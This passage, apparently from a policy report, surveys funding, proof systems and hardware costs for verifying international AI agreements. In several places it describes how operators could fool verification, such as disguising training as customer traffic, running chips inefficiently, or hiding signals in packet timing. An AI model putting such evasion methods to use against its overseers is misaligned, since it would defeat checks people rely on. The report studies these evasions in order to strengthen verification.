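CAISI would also run prize competitions, mostly with donors' money. Prizes work best when a funder can define success precisely but does not know which team or method will achieve it. In one contest, teams could use a data centre's power use and temperature to identify what kind of job it is running. IFP thinks this may be trivial when the operator is honest, so the prize should go to a method that still works when the operator disguises the job. Another contest could reward faster cryptographic proofs. These contests would be cheap to organise because they would pay only for results, but small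 teams would have to cover their own costs while competing.

IFP's more ambitious idea is a "grand challenge" to build and test verification systems. National AI institutes, companies and other teams would propose systems, and judges would choose the best. Each team would get a development budget and a small computing cluster to run real AI work. The teams would make mock agreements, such as one allowing them to use their clusters to answer questions but not to train new models. Prizes would go to teams that broke an agreement without getting caught and to teams that proved another team had broken one.

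For instance, one team might run its training job in short bursts so that its power use looked like that of customer traffic. Another team would have to find a signal that revealed the deception. This contest would produce much better evidence than a developer's own tests, because the people attacking the system would have something to gain. Lucid Computing and others are developing the idea.

The contest could not reproduce everything a government might do. A spy agency could blackmail a technician or hide a backdoor in a chip during manufacture, but competitors would be unlikely to try either. IFP therefore wants experts to look for such weaknesses on paper before the contest begins. It also accepts that some agreements may be impossible to verify even in principle, such as one that allows a certain type of training only if the purpose is to make a model safer.

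#### The pilot data centre and agency programmes

Components that each work in a testbed may still fail when combined, or slow a data centre down too much. IFP therefore proposes a pilot data centre in which every AI workload is verifiable. It expects to need a series of pilots before the design is complete, and intelligence agencies would be among the attackers who test the design.

IFP would keep this pilot separate from another proposed data centre designed to protect model weights from theft by foreign governments. Verification devices need some access to activity inside a facility, and each device gives a thief another possible way in. It may therefore be difficult to make one building both fully verifiable and as secure as possible.

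Alongside the consortium, DARPA would build complete prototypes, much as it once supported nuclear test monitoring, while the NSF would fund the underlying science. The NSF has allocated $1.5 billion over ten years to X-Labs, an initiative for technical problems that universities and companies struggle to solve in the usual ways. Verification seems to fit well because it needs expensive equipment and has few obvious customers. One percent of the X-Labs money would be $15 million, about three times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund earmarked for flexHEGs in 2024.

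IFP adds that the NSF should not spend its limited funds on verification if new philanthropists are already paying for it. So far these philanthropists have earmarked little for verification, which strengthens the case for public money.

Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres. They could also provide a fallback if governments reached an agreement before the other technology was ready.

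### What had funding by December 2026

IFP does not give an overall budget for the consortium. Its figure of $84 million a year for CAISI is mainly meant to cover a staff of 184 and a much wider set of duties, so not all of it is verification funding.

| Proposal | Existing money or legal authority | Verification funding identified |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | CAISI's general budget | None |
| Shared testbeds | None identified | None |
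| Prizes | A 2010 law lets agencies run prizes and accept private money for them | None |
| Pilot data centre | None identified | None |
| DARPA programme | AI Forge, for wider AI research | None |
| NSF programme | $1.5 billion over ten years for X-Labs | None |
| At least $84 million a year for CAISI | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2026 | None earmarked |
| Monitoring by intelligence agencies | Not public | Unknown |

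The prizes look like the easiest part to start. The 2010 law allows a non-profit to administer a federal competition, and donors can provide the prize money. Agencies are not allowed to give donors special treatment in return. That rule would matter if AI companies paid for a contest, since the winning technology might later restrict them. X-Labs would not need a new appropriation either, but the NSF would have to choose verification over other subjects.

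IFP published the plan only about four months before December, when the fiscal 2027 budget was already well advanced, so the lack of funding does not mean that Congress rejected it. Congress could still add money to that budget. Otherwise, a new programme that depends on regular appropriations will probably have to wait until fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. The consortium could start sooner with private money.

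Some bills would create more claims to verify without funding the verification. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require AI developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of the risks from models they use internally. The department would still need a way to check whether those assessments were true. IFP thinks the threat of legal action may be enough within the United States, but it would not help with developers in China.

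### Other governments

There is no known programme or award specifically for AI verification in Canada, the European Union, Singapore, Japan or South Korea. All five belong to an international network of governments with national AI institutes. IFP wants the network's members to develop verification methods together and suggests that national institutes could enter the grand challenge. Either step would give the five a reason to start funding verification work.

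Canada has the clearest connections to the field. It funded the doctoral scholarship that supported the GPT-2 experiments, and it is a partner in Britain's Alignment Project. Both are funding for adjacent research, and neither amount is known.

The European Union's AI Office may eventually pay for verification tools to help it enforce its rules on AI developers. Singapore's AI Verify is a government-backed toolkit for testing how AI systems perform, so its name is misleading to anyone searching grant records for verification research. No programme is known in Japan or South Korea, but this is somewhat weaker evidence that none exists, since a small award might appear only in a local-language register.

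No Chinese government funding has come to light either, but this is weak evidence that there is none. China does not publish detailed accounts of its security research, and it would almost certainly keep a programme to monitor American data centres secret. IFP recommended that the United States use its AI talks with China to discuss which verification technologies each side would accept, and whether the two countries or a third party should do the checking. China would need its own experts to examine any device that an American team designed, so outsiders may first learn of Chinese funding when those experts join the talks.

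## Cryptographic proofs of training: who paid and what they cost to run

A zero-knowledge proof of training would let a developer show that a model came from a declared training run without revealing the data or the weights. Researchers have built working versions since 2023, mostly for small models. Few grants are explicitly labelled as funding for this work, so the papers' acknowledgements are the best record of who paid. They list American defence agencies, the NSF and technology companies, but seldom include the amounts. Proving a full frontier training run would still cost at least hundreds of times as much as the training itself.

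### How a proof of training works

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, 2023) defined what a proof of training must establish. The developer publishes a commitment to a dataset and another to a model, then proves that running a stated algorithm on that dataset produced that model. A commitment is a short fingerprint that hides the data but no longer matches if the developer changes anything.

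The developer next converts the training into whole-number arithmetic, because proof systems cannot directly handle the rounded decimals that AI chips use. Suppose a weight is 1.25, its gradient (the correction that training suggests) is 0.40 and the learning rate is 0.5. Ordinary training would change the weight to 1.25 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 1.05. A proof that keeps two decimal places would store the three numbers as 125, 40 and 50. Multiplying 50 by 40 gives 2000, which has two digits too many, so the developer divides by 100 to get 20. The new weight is 125 − 20 = 105, which represents 1.05.

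Each of these operations becomes a constraint, an equation that the numbers must satisfy. Multiplications and subtractions are fairly easy to prove. Rounding and functions such as exponentials are harder. Most systems handle the difficult functions with lookup tables, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026). The developer commits to a table of every valid input and output, then proves that each pair in the calculation is in the table.

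Checking billions of constraints one by one would be about as slow as repeating the training. Many systems therefore use a method called sumcheck, which checks a claim about a huge sum in short rounds. In each round the inspector sends a random number, and the developer's reply halves the number of terms left to check. A sum of about a billion terms takes 30 rounds, and a developer who lied about the total would almost certainly fail one of them.

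The developer also has to join the proofs of the individual training steps. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues did this with a system called Kaizen, described in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). Each new proof also shows that the previous one was valid, so the last proof covers the entire run. That final proof was 1.36 megabytes, and an inspector could check it in 103 milliseconds, regardless of the number of steps.

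The proof hides the data and the weights, but it usually doesn't hide the training method, which is built into the program that checks the proof. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that this method is often a trade secret. The proof also doesn't establish that the data were permissible. That requires further proofs about the committed dataset, which auditors can request through a system called ZKAudit, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

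#### Proof-of-learning

Proof-of-learning takes much less computation and avoids most of this cryptography. It uses the kind of training transcript that the GPT-2 experiments tested. The inspector picks a few intervals between checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), re-runs the training from the start of each, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

A zero-knowledge proof requires the developer to do an enormous amount of computing, but the inspector may need only an ordinary computer. Proof-of-learning adds little to the developer's work beyond storage, but the inspector needs AI chips and access to the data and weights, perhaps inside a sealed facility.

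Proof-of-learning also gives a weaker guarantee. AI chips can add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding, so an honest re-run may not match the original exactly. An inspector who accepts near matches might also accept a forgery. Baker and colleagues list testing for such forgeries as an open problem.

VeriML and zkMLaaS, two frameworks for outsourced machine learning, produce cryptographic proofs for only a random sample of the training. This takes less computation than proving the whole run, but a developer who cheated in a small part of the run might escape detection.

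### What the acknowledgements reveal

Garg and colleagues credit at least 18 awards, grants and fellowships. Nine are from the NSF, two from DARPA, two from the Air Force and one from the Army Research Office. The others are from the Sloan Foundation, Visa, a Meta fund at the University of California, Berkeley, and a Berkeley fellowship in AI policy.

*Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* credits nine awards but gives no amounts. Even the full value of each award would not show what the paper cost, because academics often use one grant for several years of research and credit it in many papers. The NSF's own record of the paper links it to only one of these awards, number 1910681, and also omits the amount.

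This work addresses uses other than treaties, such as a lender that has to show it trained a model fairly or a company that has to show it did not steal one. The funding is therefore adjacent to AI verification, although an inspector could use the same mathematics.

Other research on proofs of training has closer links to companies. In *Brave Research and academic collaborators design a new framework*, Ali Shahin Shamsabadi of the browser company Brave describes a way to prove that training protected the privacy of people in the dataset. In *SUMMER*, Li and Fan (2025) proved the training of a recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time. Fan works at Cysic, which builds hardware for zero-knowledge proofs. *Training Witnesses* (2026) thanks colleagues at Microsoft Research, where one author was an intern and another a senior researcher.

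Two other papers from 2026 are particularly relevant to large language models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves how well a finished model performs. One author works for a China Telecom subsidiary. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) sets out a plan for checking frontier training runs under international agreements. Neither paper has a known funder.

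In the table, an affiliation means that an author worked or studied there, which is weaker evidence of funding than an acknowledgement.

| Work | Government agencies | Foundations, universities and institutes | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | DARPA, Air Force, Army Research Office, NSF | Sloan Foundation, Berkeley fellowship | Visa, Meta; affiliations with Meta and NTT Research |
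| Kaizen, 2024 | None identified | Affiliations with the University of Maryland and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology | None identified |
| Brave's privacy proof, 2024 | None identified | Unnamed academic collaborators | Affiliation with Brave |
| Li and Fan, 2025 | None identified | Affiliation with Rutgers University | Affiliation with Cysic |
| *Training Witnesses*, 2026 | None identified | Thanks to colleagues at New York University and Stanford | Affiliation with Microsoft |
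| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | None identified | Affiliations with three universities in China and Singapore | Affiliation with a China Telecom subsidiary |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026 | Affiliation with CNRS, the French national research centre | Affiliations with Sorbonne University and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab | None identified |

None of these entries adds to the funding total for AI verification. The paper written most directly for treaty inspectors is among those with no identified funder, which fits the pattern in the rest of the field. Foresight Institute's call comes closest to a philanthropic offer to fund this work.

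### DARPA's SIEVE programme

The largest documented sums went to general research on zero-knowledge proofs. DARPA set up its SIEVE programme (Securing Information for Encrypted Verification and Evaluation) to make these proofs practical for the complicated statements that the Defense Department might want to prove. According to the agency, proofs designed for cryptocurrencies do not necessarily scale to such statements.

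Two contracts from 2020 are public. The software company Galois, which later worked on ARIA's mathematical safety projects, won one for $12.6 million, according to its announcement *Project Fromager* (2020). Stealth Software Technologies won the other, which provided $8.5 million for only the first phase of its work, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks Stealth Software to help advance trusted computing and cryptography* (2020). The contracts total $21.1 million, about four times what the Survival and Flourishing Fund earmarked for flexHEGs in 2024.

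ExecutiveBiz reports that the Galois contract was worth $12.8 million over four years, but that DARPA obligated (legally set aside) only $2.7 million at the time of the award, so the full amount was not available at the start. The totals exclude both contracts because DARPA awarded them before 2023, although Galois's work continued until 2024.

SIEVE counts as adjacent funding because Galois was trying to prove things about software, such as whether a program is secure, without revealing how the program works. But the research made proofs much faster. Galois' *SIEVE* reports that a benchmark based on OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, took almost three days in April 2022 and under eight hours in March 2024. A second benchmark, based on the video software FFmpeg, became about ten times faster between April 2021 and March 2024.

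SIEVE may also have directly helped fund work on proofs of training. Garg and colleagues credit one DARPA agreement whose number suggests that it dates from fiscal 2020, when the agency was awarding SIEVE contracts. But they do not name the programme, and DARPA funds plenty of other cryptography.

### Money from the blockchain industry

Blockchain companies want zero-knowledge proofs for a different reason. Thousands of computers in a blockchain network may have to agree that a calculation is correct, and checking one short proof takes much less computation than having every computer repeat the work. Investors can make money from this even if they have no interest in AI agreements.

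Some cryptocurrency investors and blockchain companies build the technology themselves. *Jolt gets a 6× speedup*, by a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, describes faster proofs for ordinary computer programs. Polyhedra, a blockchain company, has a tool that converts standard AI code into a form suitable for proofs. The tool takes about 150 seconds on one processor core to prove that an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model produced a single token (a word or part of a word).

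That proves inference, the use of a finished model. A customer might want proof that a company used the advertised model instead of a cheaper one, whereas a treaty inspector would want to know how the developer trained it. Training is much harder to prove because it lasts for months and every step depends on the one before. A blockchain application can also ignore which chips did the work, but that information is very important under an agreement that limits computing.

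The tools can still be useful for both purposes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues based their cost estimates on RISC Zero, a general-purpose proof system popular with blockchain developers, and Xia and colleagues included Polyhedra's prover in their tests. Cryptographic verification research may therefore have gained more from blockchain investment than from philanthropy. The totals exclude private investment, and no blockchain foundation is known to have given a grant for proofs of AI training.

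### Measured proving times

The systems in the table prove different things on different machines, so their times cannot be used to rank them, but the times show how far researchers have got. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged.

| System | What the developer proves | Model | Proving time | Checking time |
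|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garg and colleagues, 2023 | A complete training run | Logistic regression, about 1,000 parameters | 70 minutes, excluding preparation | 27 seconds |
| Kaizen, 2024 | One training step | Image classifier, 10 million parameters | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| Li and Fan, 2025 | One training step | Recurrent network, 12 million parameters | 70 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| VeriLoRA, tested by Xia and colleagues, 2026 | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Language model, 7 billion parameters | 253 seconds | 40 seconds |
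| VeriLoRA, tested by Xia and colleagues, 2026 | One LoRA step on 2,048 tokens | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 327 seconds | 47 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues, 2026 | The main operations in one evaluation on 512 tokens | Language model, 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

Garg and colleagues took 70 minutes to prove training that itself took about one second, an overhead of roughly 4,200 times. Kaizen could handle a real neural network but was still very slow. It took 882 seconds to prove each step of 16 examples, down from 22 minutes in the preprint. At that rate, a single pass through 50,000 images would need 3,125 steps and about 32 days of proving.

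Xia and colleagues' results are the newest measurements for training steps on large language models. Memory was as much of an obstacle as speed. The 13-billion-parameter test needed 56 gigabytes on the graphics chip, so it ran on the 80-gigabyte Nvidia A100 but was too large for the 40-gigabyte version. A proof has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation, and the 7-billion-parameter model used about 2.9 terabytes in total over one step. It fitted on one chip only because the software processed one layer at a time.

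Xia and colleagues calculate that proving the 7-billion-parameter step took 11,100 times as long as the ordinary step. That ratio looks too high, because it implies that the ordinary step took 0.023 seconds. The step needs about 5.7 × 10¹³ operations and an A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ a second, so it should have taken at least 0.18 seconds. VeriLoRA's developers reported an overhead of about 1,000 times, which is more plausible. This problem does not affect the measured proving time.

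Liang and colleagues report a short proving time for a large model because they prove only its score on a test, not its training. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test questions, so the developer cannot tailor the model to them. This could support a rule that a model must pass a safety test before release, but not a limit of 10²⁵ training operations, because the proof contains no information about how the developer obtained the weights. The 131 seconds is a sum of separate estimates and measurements for the main operations, not the time for one complete proof.

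### Scaling a measured time to a frontier run

The 253-second result gives a rough idea of how much faster proofs would have to become. The calculation needs five assumptions:

- The training run is the size of Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give its size as 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, it would take 67 days.
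- A LoRA step uses four operations per parameter for each token. With 7 billion parameters and 2,048 tokens, that makes 5.7 × 10¹³ operations.
- An H100 produces proofs three times as fast as an A100, so the step takes 84 seconds to prove instead of 253.
- Proving time grows in proportion to the number of operations, and the work divides perfectly among the chips.
- The developer proves every step of the run.

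The full run contains as many operations as 6.6 × 10¹¹ of these LoRA steps. Proving them would take 5.6 × 10¹³ chip-seconds, or about 108 years on the same 16,384 chips, which is about 590 times as long as the training. If the training cost $100 million and proving cost the same per chip-second, the proof would cost about $59 billion.

A developer might accept a proof that added 10% to the cost of training. Proofs would have to become about 5,900 times faster to meet that target, or 59,000 times faster to add only 1%.

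Some of the assumptions may be too pessimistic. The 13-billion-parameter test took only 1.3 times as long as the 7-billion-parameter one, so proofs for larger models may take less time per operation. But LoRA has an advantage over full training because its original weights never change. The developer can commit to them once, whereas full training changes all the weights at every step. Also, no proof system divides its work perfectly among thousands of chips. On balance, 5,900 is probably too low. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a much higher estimate from Baker and colleagues, that proofs make training about 500,000 times as expensive. Reducing the added cost to 10% would take a five-million-fold improvement.

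If proofs of training improved as quickly as the SIEVE benchmarks for OpenSSL and FFmpeg did, a 5,900-fold gain would take about seven to eleven years. Two software benchmarks are thin evidence for a forecast about AI, but they suggest that progress at this rate would come too late for an agreement in the next few years.

### Whether verification needs special hardware

Shavit already considered these costs prohibitive in 2023, and they are the main reason to put verification into hardware instead. Baker and colleagues recommend six layers of verification, which rely on chips, network taps, sensors and people rather than zero-knowledge proofs. A secure chip can record its work with little delay, but the inspecting state has to trust the chip's maker.

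Faster hardware for producing proofs has not yet made much difference. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 designs, some of which speed up individual operations by hundreds or even thousands of times. The whole proof usually speeds up much less because another operation becomes the bottleneck. Chimera, for example, made the sumcheck step about eight times faster but the complete proof only 1.3 to 1.6 times faster. Only three of the 20 designs had been tried on a machine-learning model, and none on a language model.

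Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues accept that existing systems are far too slow, but they think the developer should prove only part of the calculation. In their plan, the developer first commits to the training method, the dataset and the initial weights. During training, the chips continually publish fingerprints of selected intermediate results, while network taps independently fingerprint the traffic between servers. The inspector later picks a training step at random, and the developer repeats it on ordinary AI chips and produces a zero-knowledge proof for a random sample of the numbers computed in it.

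The savings come from sampling. A large matrix multiplication can produce millions of numbers, but checking 4,605 of them would almost certainly reveal an error that affected at least 1% of the total. The proof covers the floating-point arithmetic that the chips performed, not a whole-number approximation. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their method would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, or $2 million to $10 million on a $100 million run, mostly because the chips would have to produce exactly the same result each time.

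Based on the same paper's figures, proving one sampled step of the 405-billion-parameter model would take about 7,200 additional chip-hours. One percent of the computing used in the 67-day run would be enough for about 36 such proofs. If the developer had falsified 10% of the steps, 36 random checks would catch at least one of them about 98% of the time, but this would fall to about 30% if only 1% were falsified. Smaller challenges that cover only part of a step would allow more checks with the same amount of computing. Sampling is therefore a good way to expose a largely fictional training run, but it would probably miss a short burst of forbidden training.

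So far this is a design, and its overhead has only been estimated. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a prototype is possible within about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for new verification chips, but they list 13 unsolved problems. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of a full language-model training step in the arithmetic that chips use. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. The 2% to 10% estimate also leaves out a common way of dividing a model among chips, for which exact repeatability currently adds much more overhead.

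The plan still needs hardware, because without the network taps a developer could publish consistent fingerprints for a training run that never took place. With better cryptography, however, inspectors might need only a fairly simple device on the network instead of a redesigned AI chip.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider developing a proof of a training step, which does not yet exist, their riskiest milestone, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the whole method. They propose trying it first on a model with as few as a million parameters. Training a model that small takes very little computing, so an ordinary research grant could probably pay for the attempt.

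## Estimated costs of chip-based and data-centre verification

Verification hardware costs more to develop than a proof of one small training step, but one large funder could probably afford a prototype. Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple (2025), in an essay for IFP, estimated that about $30 million over three years would bring chip-based verification to readiness level 5 or 6, after which industry would take over. No similar estimate is known for equipping working data centres, but the cost would probably be at least 25 times higher, because it depends on how many machines need new devices.

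### The cost of a prototype

Ammann and Dalrymple based their $30 million estimate on the flexHEG design. A dedicated team would build the components and show that they work together under realistic conditions. Ammann and Dalrymple do not break the figure down or explain how they arrived at it. At $250,000 per engineer per year, $30 million would pay for 40 engineers for three years, with nothing left for equipment.

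Because the estimate stops at a prototype, it leaves out:

- engineering for mass production, such as reducing energy use and making repairs practical
- making the devices and fitting them to chips in data centres
- inspectors, secure supply chains and other running costs
- the search for undeclared data centres

Ammann and Dalrymple suggest either a DARPA-style programme, in which several teams would compete, or a single focused research organisation (FRO). If three teams split the money, each would get $10 million, which would barely pay for the staff to build one complete system.

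That comparison comes from the roadmap by Petrie and Aarne, who think an outside group could develop a working flexHEG for $10 million to $100 million. They divide the work into four projects and estimate the labour for each. The totals in the table are sums of their figures.

| Project | What the team would produce | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Enclosure | A design that reveals tampering and does not disrupt the data centre too much | 2–10 |
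| Secure processor | A study of existing network cards, then an open design for a new processor | 12–44 |
| Record of the chip's work | A language for describing what each chip computed, and checks that the description is true | About 24 |
| Automatic rule checks | Software that decides whether the recorded work complies with the rules | 4 to 14 or more |
| **Total** | | **42 to 92 or more** |

At $250,000 per person-year, the labour would cost about $10.5 million to $23 million. The bottom of the $10 million to $100 million range therefore looks too low, since the team must also manufacture the processor, combine the four parts and pay experts to attack the result. A $30 million budget would leave $7 million to $19.5 million for those tasks, which seems reasonable for a prototype. Longview's proposed seed grant of $2 million to $10 million would not cover even the lowest labour estimate.

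The two estimates are roughly consistent, but this is weak confirmation because they come from the same small group. Ammann and Dalrymple co-wrote another part of the flexHEG series with Petrie and Aarne. None of the four has published a price quote from a chip manufacturer, which would help check the high end of the range.

Petrie and Aarne are most uncertain about how easily a flexHEG would fit into current hardware. If integration is easy, they think data centres could start using it within two to four years, through a firmware update or added devices. They wanted it ready by 2027, in time for the large data centres that companies planned to build between 2025 and 2030. On the same schedule, a project started in early 2027 would finish between 2029 and 2031, when owners would have installed many more chips that needed retrofitting.

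### Development times by mechanism

Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to design and implement a wide range of mechanisms. They rated feasibility as "high" if they knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" if the mechanism needed some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

| Mechanism | Years | Feasibility | Usable with existing chips? |
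|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on network links between groups of chips | 1–2 | High | Yes |
| Power and other sensors | 1–2 | High | Yes |
| Location checks using timed signals | 2–4 | High | Possibly, if the chips' secret keys are secure |
| Tamper-evident chips | 1–5 | High | With some methods |
| Tamper-proof chips | 1–5 | Medium | With some methods |
| flexHEG | 2–5 | Medium | Yes, as an added device |
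| Re-running part of the declared work | 1–5 | Medium | Yes |
| Data centre that both sides trust | 1–6 | Medium | Possibly, but it may need new chips |
| Chips that can only connect to a small fixed group | 3–5 | Medium | No |

These time estimates assume that governments treat AI risks as urgently as the United States treated terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Scher and Thiergart call this assumption very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the estimates, which they made quickly. The estimates probably reflect how long development would take with plentiful money and cooperation. It would take longer with a few small grants.

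They did not estimate costs, but their definition of "medium" suggests that the innovation needed for a single medium-rated mechanism should cost less than $50 million, the cost of 200 experts at $250,000 each. This excludes implementation, which they expect to require thousands of people for many mechanisms.

The time estimates date from November 2024. IFP describes research becoming more automated, which could shorten the work on workload records and rule checks. Automation would probably help less with manufacturing an enclosure or testing whether a skilled attacker can open it without leaving a trace.

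*Verification for International AI Governance* estimates that rules on data-centre computing would become verifiable after five years of serious effort, which roughly matches the longer times in the table.

Governments that need verification sooner could rely on physical inspections instead of new technology. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start counting chips in declared data centres within a year. This needs little research funding, but states would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings.

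### What test hardware costs

Verification teams need AI hardware to experiment on. According to IFP's August 2026 plan, one leading AI server costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and a rack-scale system costs over $3 million. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for prototyping might cost tens of millions. *Valuing AI Servers*, by the valuation firm Kroll, gives similar prices of $100,000 to $500,000 for a previous-generation server and up to $3.5 million for a current rack.

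The largest flexHEG grant of 2024, $1.2 million, would therefore have bought a few servers but not a modern rack. A team that bought its ideal cluster could use up Ammann and Dalrymple's entire $30 million. Their figure is realistic only if the team can borrow hardware or do most of its work on smaller systems.

IFP envisions borrowing hardware for the testbeds that its proposed consortium would run. Borrowing would be even more important for the "grand challenge", in which each competing team would get a cluster using less than 1 megawatt. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, so a 1-megawatt cluster would hold around 770. At $30,000 each, the chips alone would cost about $23 million per team, or $115 million for five teams. Smaller clusters would be much cheaper, but might not show whether a mechanism still works when hundreds of chips train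 one model together.

Some research costs much less. Petrie and Aarne suggest prototyping the workload records on a reprogrammable network card attached to a leading chip, and the rule checks need only software. A team testing ways to destroy or enclose a chip can start with obsolete chips, as the engineer who used detonators did.

### What each part of a deployed system would cost

A deployed system has to be cheap compared with the hardware it monitors. Petrie and Aarne's rough guess is that owners would accept an extra 1% to 2% on top of the hardware cost in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it and 20% if political or company leaders strongly supported it. Published costs cover only some of the parts, and they are mostly for equipment rather than the people who would install and guard it.

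#### Location checks

Location checks may require only a firmware update and some ordinary servers in known places. The cost depends mainly on whether attackers can extract a chip's secret key. If they can, the owner has to enclose the chip or replace it, which makes an otherwise cheap mechanism expensive. Scher and Thiergart think a secure processor fitted beside the chip could solve the problem after one or two years of development and another year of manufacturing and retrofitting.

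The only official figure found covers the cost to regulators, not the cost of the technology. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require exporters of advanced AI chips to use security mechanisms that might include location trackers, audits or legal attestations. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the government's export-control agency would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at an average of $240,000 a year each, for a total of $12 million over 2026–2031.

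The Congressional Budget Office also expected the bill's private-sector mandate to cost companies less than $214 million a year. That estimate excludes what exporters would spend on location trackers, because the budget rules do not count conditions attached to a licence as a mandate. The mandate covers only companies that do not need an export licence but would have to give the government information on request.

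#### Network taps

Network taps can be added to existing data centres, and their cost depends mostly on how much traffic they have to handle. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that taps on a data centre's external links would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, and taps on its internal optical links about 0.2% to 1.5%. For a $1 billion data centre, that is under $100,000 for the external links and $2 million to $15 million for the internal ones.

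The difference arises because the outside links carry mainly customers' questions and the model's answers, while the internal links carry the much larger volume of data that chips exchange as they work together. Cankaya therefore expects internal taps to record random samples rather than all traffic. The aim is to keep the cost of taps below 5% of the cost of the monitored computing, and ideally below 1%. Internal taps cost well below 5% but might exceed 1%.

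Two technical problems could raise the price. A passive tap splits the light in an optical fibre, which weakens the signal, so some links may need amplifiers. Many connections within a rack are copper, which cannot be split this way, so the 0.2% to 1.5% estimate covers only an incomplete view of what the chips are doing. Tapping the copper links would require help from the companies that make the switches or signal boosters, and Cankaya expects at least a year of preparation before manufacturing could begin.

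Edge taps could reveal much more if nobody could hide messages in the traffic passing through them. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) designed a gateway device that removes hidden signals, such as messages encoded in the timing of data packets. They expected a demonstration device to cost as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, plus relatively cheap parts. Four engineers would cost about $330,000 for four months. Building the device would be one of the cheapest useful experiments in the field, and it would test an important assumption behind the low price of edge taps.

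#### Power sensors

Owners could fit power sensors to existing servers without interrupting the chips' work. No published price for these sensors has been found. Baker and colleagues think a precise system might need one sensor per chip, or millions in total. One sensor per rack would be much cheaper but would allow larger errors. In Nvidia's NVL72 racks, which hold 72 chips each, it would cut the number of sensors by a factor of 72.

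The sensors are probably simple. More of the research cost is likely to go on software that predicts a declared job's power use. Manufacturing could also cause delays. Scher and Thiergart think mass production could take many months to a couple of years.

Developers may be able to fool low-cost sensors fairly cheaply. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a developer could disguise training as ordinary use by running the chips less efficiently, perhaps at an extra cost of 20%, which a state determined to cheat could easily afford. Sensors would then need support from recomputation or network taps, which would add to the cost of relying on them.

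#### Tamper-resistant enclosures

The flexHEG enclosure protects a single chip, but inspectors could also put a larger enclosure around a group of racks. This would stop a cheater from bypassing the network taps by having equipment communicate secretly through radio, sound or power cables.

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) describes how to add the larger kind to an existing data centre. Sheet metal surrounds eight racks, jammers drown out radio signals, filters clean the power lines and sensors monitor for anything unexpected. The estimated cost of parts is below 1% of the price of the equipment inside. Eight racks at $3 million to $3.5 million each cost $24 million to $28 million, so the parts would cost less than about $280,000.

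The design is cheap partly because it lets a little data leak out. At 5 kilobits a second, smuggling out a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. The cost estimate comes from three weeks of research and excludes the guards, unannounced inspections and dismantling of sample servers on which the design relies. Those could easily cost more than the metal. Enclosing each rack separately would give inspectors tighter control but cost more.

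A flexHEG enclosure has no published unit price, and repairs could add to its running cost. Petrie and Aarne note that Meta's training run for Llama 3, on 16,000 chips, was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and that hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. Some faults can be fixed without opening a server, but if an inspector had to watch each repair and reseal the enclosure, a large data centre might need inspectors on duty at all times. Leaving broken chips in place would save labour but waste expensive hardware.

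#### Trusted clusters and recomputation

Recomputation requires no changes to the chips under inspection, but it needs a separate cluster that both sides trust. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspecting state provide and secure the machines while the other state supervises their use and controls what information leaves. The costs include AI chips, a guarded building and staff from both sides.

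The inspecting state may not trust any chip of the type it is checking. It could emulate that chip on other hardware, but an expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues put the overhead at around 10,000 times. Baker and colleagues think it would be more practical to use real chips, add security around them and compare their results with those from other types of hardware.

No published price for recomputation has been found, so the following figures are a calculation. They use the same Llama-sized training run as the zero-knowledge proof estimate, with 16,384 H100 chips running for about 67 days. Inspectors re-run 300 random segments of the training run, which gives them about a 95% chance of catching a run in which 1% of segments are false. Each segment begins at one saved copy of the model and ends at the next. Each copy takes up 5 terabytes, and a server with eight chips costs $300,000.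 The trusted cluster needs at least 128 chips to hold the model and has 67 days to re-run the segments.

| Time between saved copies | Share of the run repeated | Servers in the trusted cluster | Cost of servers | Storage for all the copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
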